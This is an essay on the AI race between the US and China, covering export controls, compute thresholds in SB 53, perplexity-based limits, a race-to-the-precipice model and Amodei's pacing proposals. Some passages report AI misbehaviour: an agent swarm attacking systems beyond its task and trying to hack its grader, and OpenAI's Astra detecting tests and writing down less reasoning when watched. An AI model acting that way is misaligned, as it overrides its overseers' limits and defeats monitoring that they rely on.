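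Anthropic points out that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the export controls, so the controls didn't start this effort. But they do give Huawei customers who would otherwise choose Nvidia. For the next few years, the controls probably hold Chinese developers back more than they help them. It is much harder to say what will happen once Huawei can produce chips in large numbers.

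### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, but only if they stop chip smuggling and the use of restricted chips abroad, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and prevent distillation. This forecast needs checking because Anthropic competes with the companies these measures would hurt, some of which sell similar services for less.

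The paper cites a study estimating that stronger restrictions would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, an 11-fold gap gives a lead of 11 months. The lower end of Anthropic's range is therefore plausible, but only if Chinese developers almost completely stop benefiting from American work. A 24-month lead would require either a 169-fold gap in effective compute at the same growth rate, or an 11-fold gap with growth of only about threefold a year. Anthropic expects progress to speed up, which by itself would shorten the lead.

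Anthropic argues that a compute advantage compounds through experiments and AI researchers, so the gap in effective compute will grow. That could happen, but the measured lag has shown no clear trend since early 2025.

The company has also changed its emphasis. In May the paper attributed most past gains in capability to "simply using more" compute. In December the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that algorithmic progress had dominated capability growth in the past few years, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The two statements are compatible if the compute went into experiments that produced the better algorithms. In that case, the compute used for a single model is a poor guide to a developer's strength.

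Critics object to the export controls for different reasons. Heim thinks preventing Chinese models from matching American ones is the wrong goal, because the larger American advantage is in running AI across the economy. Chinese officials and state media say the controls are futile. Anthropic, whose own paper is an attempt to influence American policy, dismisses that claim as probably an attempt to do the same.

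### The rental rules of autumn 2026

For years Chinese companies could legally use chips they weren't allowed to buy, because American export law covered sales but not remote access. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close this loophole, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill, as Anthropic notes.

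In the autumn the Department of Commerce tightened its rules on how data centres rent compute to Chinese customers, after a scandal involving Nvidia and the company Megaspeed. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region now have more capacity than they can rent out, and a Reuters report that Z.ai has postponed its releases because it lacks chips.

A restriction on renting can work much faster than a ban on sales, because a sales ban leaves the buyer with the chips it already has. The unused capacity is good evidence that the new rules had an effect. Z.ai's delay is weaker evidence that the rules will slow Chinese AI as a whole, because it concerns one company and American developers were making distillation harder at the same time. DeepSeek should be less exposed to the rules if its move to Huawei's chips succeeds.

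### How a fixed threshold decays

Some laws regulate AI developers based on how much compute they use to train a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), every developer of such a model must publish a transparency report and report safety incidents to the state, and developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold.

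If software progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of a each year, then after t years

compute needed = 10²⁶ / aᵗ

The table also gives a rough cost for the training run, based on H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, a starting price of $2 per chip-hour, and chip performance per dollar that improves by 49% a year.

| Years | Compute at 3× a year (FLOP) | Cost | Compute at 10× a year (FLOP) | Cost |
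|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | $140 million | 10²⁶ | $140 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | $31 million | 10²⁵ | $9 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | $7 million | 10²⁴ | $600,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | $1.6 million | 10²³ | $40,000 |

After two years, a developer could train an equally capable model with a ninth or a hundredth of the compute and stay well below the threshold. Legislators might accept this if they only wanted to supervise the most advanced models, because the leaders would normally keep using more compute. But most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, has said that some of them advanced the frontier. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in any one training run. Kaplan and McCandlish led the 2020 work on scaling laws that encouraged people to judge models by their training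 compute.

Since June, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. If efficiency triples each year, lowering the threshold to that level would offset about two years of efficiency gains. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, it would offset one. Based on the earlier estimates for Chinese models, the 10²⁵ threshold would cover Kimi K3 but narrowly miss DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

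Distillation further weakens compute thresholds. When DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's answers, the extra training took only about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A rule that counts only the student model's training compute leaves out the compute used to develop the teacher. It also misses compute used after training, and a model below the threshold can do better on hard problems if its user has it reason for longer.

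The usual defence of compute thresholds is that they are only a first filter. A developer knows how much compute it plans to use before training starts, when there is no model to test. Distillation also needs a stronger teacher model, so the first model with a dangerous capability may still be above the limit. SB 53 also doesn't ban anything based on compute. As *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains, the law is meant to produce evidence about risks by requiring developers to disclose what they do. If the law misses a model, the state loses information, which is less serious than failing to enforce a ban.

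A missed model matters more in an international agreement to limit AI. In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would let researchers publish better algorithms on the assumption that inspectors can watch every cluster large enough to use them. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need nearly ten months for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, then after two years the same cluster could train an equally capable model in about a month.

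Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covered only "most" of its models, so the strongest could have used more compute. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, a model as good as Fable 5 would still take 10²⁶ FLOP. Those numbers are guesses, but even if they are right, the next improvement in efficiency would bring a new model at Fable 5's level below a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

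According to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, California's advisers recommended in 2025 that the state use thresholds it could update, based on a model's capabilities, number of users and risks as well as compute. The state went further in November 2026, when the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* announced recommendations for minimum standards for all AI companies, independent testing during training as well as before release, and a power to order emergency shutdowns.

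Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes a recommendation that the state cap the compute a company devotes to having AI do AI research. Such a cap wouldn't depend on the size of any one training run. But a cap set as a fixed number of operations would also become less strict as AI systems came to need less compute for the same research, and a cap set as a share of the company's compute would grow with its stock of chips. Either version would need inspectors who could tell AI-led research from ordinary research in which people use AI assistants. The recommendations are not yet law.

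### Measuring the model instead

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on how well a model predicts text. The measure is called perplexity:

perplexity = e^L, where L = −average of ln p(actual next token)

L is the loss from the scaling laws, also called log-perplexity. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives values measured on company code that the models had not seen in training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, making it as uncertain as a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens. GPT-4 reached 0.91 and could reason usefully in steps. A model at about 0.76, equivalent to 2.1 tokens, began producing important new results in mathematics.

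Pachocki expects more new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI's best unreleased model was already at 0.732 in November. Under the proposal, developers would agree not to pass a certain level until they had reached a specified milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

A limit on loss would appeal to a regulator because loss falls whether a developer buys more chips or finds a better way to pre-train. The limit therefore doesn't weaken with every gain in pre-training efficiency, as a limit on FLOP does. But it misses much of the progress made after pre-training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-5.2 was little better on OpenAI's graph than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training.

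Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praising OpenAI for publishing its figures and releasing Anthropic's. But Kaplan saw three problems with using loss as a limit.

Loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores on a composite capability index rose from 130 to 140.5. A limit on loss set between the values for GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

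Developers could also manipulate the measure at little cost, because customers don't pay for low loss. For example, they could change the last phase of pre-training so that the loss looked worse but the finished product was just as good. To get a worse score on a capability index, by contrast, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on pre-training would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which might be less safe. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, the smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 for misaligned behaviour and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored a lower 2.67. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan considers this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising that it was being tested. But larger pre-trained models can do more reasoning without writing it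 down, which makes them harder to monitor. This is one of OpenAI's reasons for wanting a limit.

The two companies disagree less than this exchange suggests. Pachocki had said that one weakness of perplexity is that it doesn't count gains from reasoning, and wanted limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up research. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access to unreleased models. Lorica (2026) similarly argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of development work and people's ability to monitor it deserve as much attention as model performance.

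Capability scores also have weaknesses, because developers can prepare for public tests and get a score only after building the model. Loss can be measured sooner but is hard to compare between companies. Microsoft could report that its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's scale because it used OpenAI's test data and its way of dividing text into tokens. Anthropic's figure of 0.237 for Fable 5.2 comes from a different test, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's. A single limit for all companies would require a shared test that developers keep out of their training data.

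### What a lag is worth to defenders

Even if controls can't stop a capability from spreading, they can give people time to prepare for it. That time runs from when defenders first get a model with a dangerous skill to when attackers can use an equally skilled one without effective safeguards. A leader can lengthen it by giving defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that, with the model's help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025.

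The period often ends with an open-weight release, because anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards. Those safeguards may be weak to begin with. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that when testers used a common trick to get around restrictions, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

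In cybersecurity, open-weight models were six to seven months behind in October. By the lag formula, halving the followers' compute would add about three months to that lag. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly defenders can find the flaws, repair them and get users to install the repairs. GLM-5.3 turned Firefox's fixes into attacks, which shows why the last step matters.

Defenders will also have less time if AI progresses faster, because the same compute gap then gives a shorter lag.

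## Does the race leave the leaders room to slow down?

The leaders probably have several months of room against Chinese developers, but very little against one another. In 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for pacing, which means slowing frontier development to leave time for safety work. A leader that slows down gives up some of its lead, so its room depends on how long the lead is and what the followers do in the meantime.

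### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models AI development as a race in which precautions slow teams down. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

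A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The enmity, e, is 1 if losing to the rival seems as bad as a disaster, and 0 if the team doesn't care who wins.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.9 and team B has 0.6, both teams know this, and e is 1. If A chooses a safety of 0.5, its score is 0.4. B can beat that by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. B gets nothing if A wins, so it takes the risk for an almost 20% chance of success. A therefore has to lower its safety to 0.3. B could then win only by dropping every precaution, which would make a disaster certain, so B gives up. A wins, with a 70% chance of disaster.

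If e is 0.5, A can choose a safety of 0.6. B expects 0.3 from letting A win (half the value of A's success, times 0.6) and no more than 0.3 from racing, so it has no reason to race. The chance of disaster falls to 40%. In general, if Δ is the difference in capability,

leader's safety = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

The model measures leads and precautions in the same units, so both can be converted into time. Suppose full precautions would take a year. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is seven months ahead spends seven months on precautions, and one that is two months ahead spends two. With less enmity, a leader can spend longer on precautions than its lead, because the follower would rather let it win than take a bigger risk.

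Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. A high µ means that capability matters much more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when e is 1:

| Teams | µ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
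| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

In these examples, the risk rises when there are more teams or when the teams have more information. Teams that know they are close to each other have a reason to cut corners, while a team that knows nothing may be safely ahead and has less to gain from cutting them. When every team knows all the capabilities, halving the enmity reduces the risk exactly as much as doubling µ.

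A race decided by compute resembles the bottom right of each group of rows. Cutting corners can't make up for a tenfold shortage of chips, so µ is high, and competitors can roughly count one another's data centres. In a race decided by ideas, leads are smaller and hidden. If µ is 4 for the compute race and 1 for the ideas race, the risk in the model with two teams is 23% for compute and 67% for ideas. Visibility makes the compute race more dangerous than it would otherwise be, but its larger leads lower the risk by more.

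That result applies only if compute separates the competitors. It separates American developers from Chinese ones, but the leading American companies have similar amounts of it. Differences in compute alone would put the others between half a month and five months behind OpenAI. A small lead that everyone can see is the worst case in the model, because the leader's safety falls to zero as the lead (Δ) does.

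The model is too simple in several ways. It has a single finish line and assumes that safety only slows a team down. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race* objected that teams also need some safety to build a system that works, and suggested adding a government regulator. Armstrong and colleagues mention uncertain information and different levels of enmity between different teams as possible refinements. For AI in 2026, though, the biggest omission is that followers learn a great deal from the leader's AI models, so their capability depends partly on the leader's.

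### Amodei's limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The second was what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack and tried to hack the program that graded its work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

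He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. Researchers can learn a lot from current models, so he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes first putting outside evaluators inside each company, then having companies in democratic countries agree on common limits, and finally seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments.

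Amodei set a limit for the second step: "Pacing within democracies will be limited by the lead that US companies have". Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research centre GovAI, quotes this passage in an essay for ChinaTalk. If US companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that Amodei therefore wants chip restrictions and measures against distillation to lengthen the lead.

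This is the rule from the two-team example with an enmity of 1, and it holds however the leader spreads out its slowdown. Suppose the leader has a nine-month lead and works at half its normal speed. If the follower doesn't slow down, it catches up after 18 months. By then the leader has made nine months of progress instead of 18, so it has delayed its work by nine months, the length of its lead.

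Amodei wants a year or two, but measured leads are shorter. For him to get that much time, either the United States has to extend its lead considerably or the limit has to be less strict than it looks.

### Followers that slow down too

ChinaTalk argued in December 2026 that the leaders have more room to slow down. It adds two months to Epoch AI's seven-month lag for Chinese models, to account for models that American companies have not released. It estimates that the lag would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not build on American work. Because they depend so much on that work, they would probably slow down if American companies did. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States may not need an agreement with China to regulate its own companies.

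It considers two kinds of slowdown. In the first, the government restricts what companies can use, such as their compute or AI systems that do AI research. The lag formula gives the cost of a one-off cut in the leader's compute:

months lost = 12 × ln(old compute / new compute) / ln(G)

With effective compute growing 13-fold a year (G = 13), as before, and a nine-month lead:

| Share of compute given up | Months lost | Lead left |
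|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 8 months |
| 50% | 3 | 6 months |
| 75% | 6.5 | 2.5 months |
| 90% | 11 | None |

A leader could thus give up half its compute and still keep most of its lead. The actual loss would be somewhat larger, because the leader would also run fewer experiments. Under Ryan Greenblatt's formula for research speed, halving experiment compute slows software progress by about a quarter, which would set the leader back roughly another month for each year the cut lasted.

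In the second kind of slowdown, companies keep developing at full speed but wait longer to release each new model. Followers then have only older models to learn from. If American companies waited an extra six months, Chinese ones would get new models to learn from about six months later, so the balance might not change much. ChinaTalk thinks the true gap could even widen. But it doesn't count this as pacing, because capabilities inside the companies would grow as quickly as before. A delay gives outsiders time to prepare for a dangerous model, but doesn't help much if the danger is that the model speeds up research or escapes control inside the company.

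If the American companies stopped completely, Chinese developers would catch up in about seven months if American help stayed just as valuable to the end, or in the full 13 to 14 months if it became worthless immediately. The answer is probably in between, because a follower learns less from a stronger model as the gap closes. In Gan's model, which also includes this effect, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up. The followers' dependence could therefore almost double the room that Amodei's rule allows, but this would only just reach the lower end of his year or two.

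Its assumptions also need testing. The weakest is the estimate of how much distillation helps, which rests on very few experiments. If Anthropic's and OpenAI's new protections against distillation work, Chinese developers will depend less on new American models and will have less reason to slow down when American developers do. Otherwise, the dependence will continue. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in which resellers offer access to Claude through foreign servers, and some also sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data.

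The calculation also assumes that the followers' compute keeps growing at its old rate. Tighter export and rental rules would slow that growth, but a cap on American developers could speed it up, because the chips they didn't buy would go to somebody else. 80,000 Hours notes that in the current shortage, American customers readily buy any chip that doesn't go to China. Under a cap there might be fewer such customers, so the government would have to enforce its chip rules even more carefully.

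Faster progress would also change the size of the lead. thezvi reports that METR's best estimate of the recent speedup at Anthropic is about twofold, with a range of 1.3 to 3. If developers in both countries moved twice as fast, a nine-month lead would shrink to four and a half months, but if only the Americans did, their lead would grow. A leader that slowed down by giving up AI-driven research would lose the speedup that could widen its lead.

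Nobody knows exactly how long the lead is. Estimates for the past year range from two to ten months, depending on the test. Nathan Lambert argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. A cautious government would therefore plan to use only part of its estimated lead.

These objections weaken ChinaTalk's argument without overturning it. A moderate American slowdown would probably leave the United States ahead of China. But the argument doesn't apply to a company that slows down alone, because its nearest competitors are American and depend on it much less than China depends on the United States.

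### What the companies have done

In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. It used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring.

80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* reports that outside testers then found OpenAI's new model, Astra, could tell about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. The testers couldn't say whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have allowed the second team's choice in the race model, by letting the company relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

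Anthropic had already held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The delay shows that a leader can slow down alone and stay near the front, though it gives up some of its lead.

Amodei announced further steps on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment work. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Alignment, security and safety research are exempt. Amodei wants the law to require all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days at first.

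Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects of these measures in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). The figures are medians of very wide ranges, and those for the waiting periods assume that the rule stays in force as AI takes over more of the research:

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
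|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

By contrast, in Lifland's model the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate.

The effect is so small because research continues during the delay. Anthropic can keep testing new methods, generating data and improving its existing models with reinforcement learning, and it can use the chips set aside for the run for other work. When the run starts, the company can use what it learned in the meantime, which makes up some of the lost time.

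Pre-training has also become a small part of the work. Qian cites SemiAnalysis' estimate that pre-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute fell from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% in late 2026. Delaying 7% of the work by 42 days is equivalent to delaying all of it by about three days. Lifland's model doesn't do this calculation, and share of compute is only a rough measure of importance, but the calculation shows why the answer is days and not weeks.

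In 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on large models. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reports that most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. Chips and methods would also keep improving during the pause, so models might advance in one jump when it ended. Critics called this a compute overhang and considered it more dangerous than gradual progress.

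A waiting period works differently because it delays when each new model can start helping to build the next. These delays add up, so the later milestone moves by more than the earlier one. Even so, the 60- to 90-day wait would set American companies back by less than most estimates of their lead. By Amodei's rule, the United States would have room for the wait, provided that it bound every American company and that progress didn't speed up too much.

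Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. The company also decides which research counts as safety work. It had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its October filing to sell shares, so the November essay presented an existing decision as a new step. A false statement in that filing would have carried legal risks, which is a reason to believe the delay is real.

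The embedded evaluators are supposed to solve this problem. But thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets.

### The dispute over slowing down

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, made the best-known argument against delay in June, before Amodei's essays. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts," he said in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. He was arguing against a regulator that would approve AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. After the first essay, he asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026).

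If approvals took several months for each model and stopped development in the meantime, they could use up much of a lead that short. But the argument depends on counting every month of delay as a month lost to China. Counted that way, a six-week training delay uses up a fifth of Sacks's lead, whereas Lifland estimates that it is worth about 1%. A delay in releasing a model may not reduce the lead over China at all. 80,000 Hours adds that as an adviser Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales, which is hard to reconcile with the view that every month counts.

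A company may slow down whenever it likes, but it can't make its rivals do the same. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed a letter, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the American government to support tools for pacing the whole frontier. Amodei notes that some agreements between competitors would be legally difficult without government support.

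That support is uncertain. President Trump dismissed the talk of risks to humanity as a "hoax" that helps China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which saw Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI. In the model's terms, both governments' enmity is high, so the leader can slow down only as much as its lead allows.

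Qian doubts that a longer lead would change anybody's mind. People in Washington told her that stricter controls would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with pacing. When she asked how far ahead was far enough, nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the fear of China no longer tracks the measured gap, because people also consider China's other apparent strengths.

She argues that most of these strengths matter little for a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips China lacks. Famous researchers have returned to China, but 87 of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still there in 2025. People also mistake the government's stated ambitions for achievements.

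One way to lengthen the lead is to speed up American AI development, including through AI-driven research, but this is what pacing is meant to slow down. On Qian's argument, a government that keeps waiting for a more comfortable lead may therefore create the danger it wanted the lead to guard against. It could avoid this by deciding in advance how many months of lead it needs. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader never needs a lead longer than the time that full precautions would take.

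But people disagree about that time even more than about the lead. Amodei hopes for one or two years. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than any plausible American lead, and that an agreement with China is therefore probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show that it is serious. It would resume only if negotiations failed, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. If Lifland is right about the time needed, ChinaTalk's extra months hardly matter.

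The Institute for Progress is more cautious. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan want the government to prepare for pacing without committing to it yet. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues propose setting thresholds at which automated research becomes too risky. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move resources from the riskiest research into safety or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. They also want to extend America's lead over China to gain time and a stronger position in negotiations.

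Other critics think Anthropic's conduct matters more than its proposals. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The statement says Anthropic warns of self-improving AI that could escape human control, "yet races to build it first" (quoted in The National, *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*, 2026). Its signers include people who want AI to advance faster and people who want it to slow down.

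There is evidence for the charge that Anthropic is racing. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Anthropic told investors about a "virtuous cycle", in which each version of Claude helps build the next and may give the company a competitive advantage. In February, Anthropic had also dropped a commitment to pause on its own if its safety measures were inadequate.

Amodei argues in his defence that a leading company can pull others towards better practices. He says that when new employees tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become more interested in it. He admits that this works best when the company is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. OpenAI did follow Anthropic in promising access to embedded evaluators, so the effect exists. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*,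 agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the company that is currently winning decide how the industry should be regulated.

The two-team example supports part of each side's case. A strong extra competitor shortens the leader's lead and so makes everyone less careful. But if Anthropic alone slowed down, OpenAI and Google would still be racing each other with similar amounts of compute, and Anthropic, which had warned about the danger, would have less influence over them.
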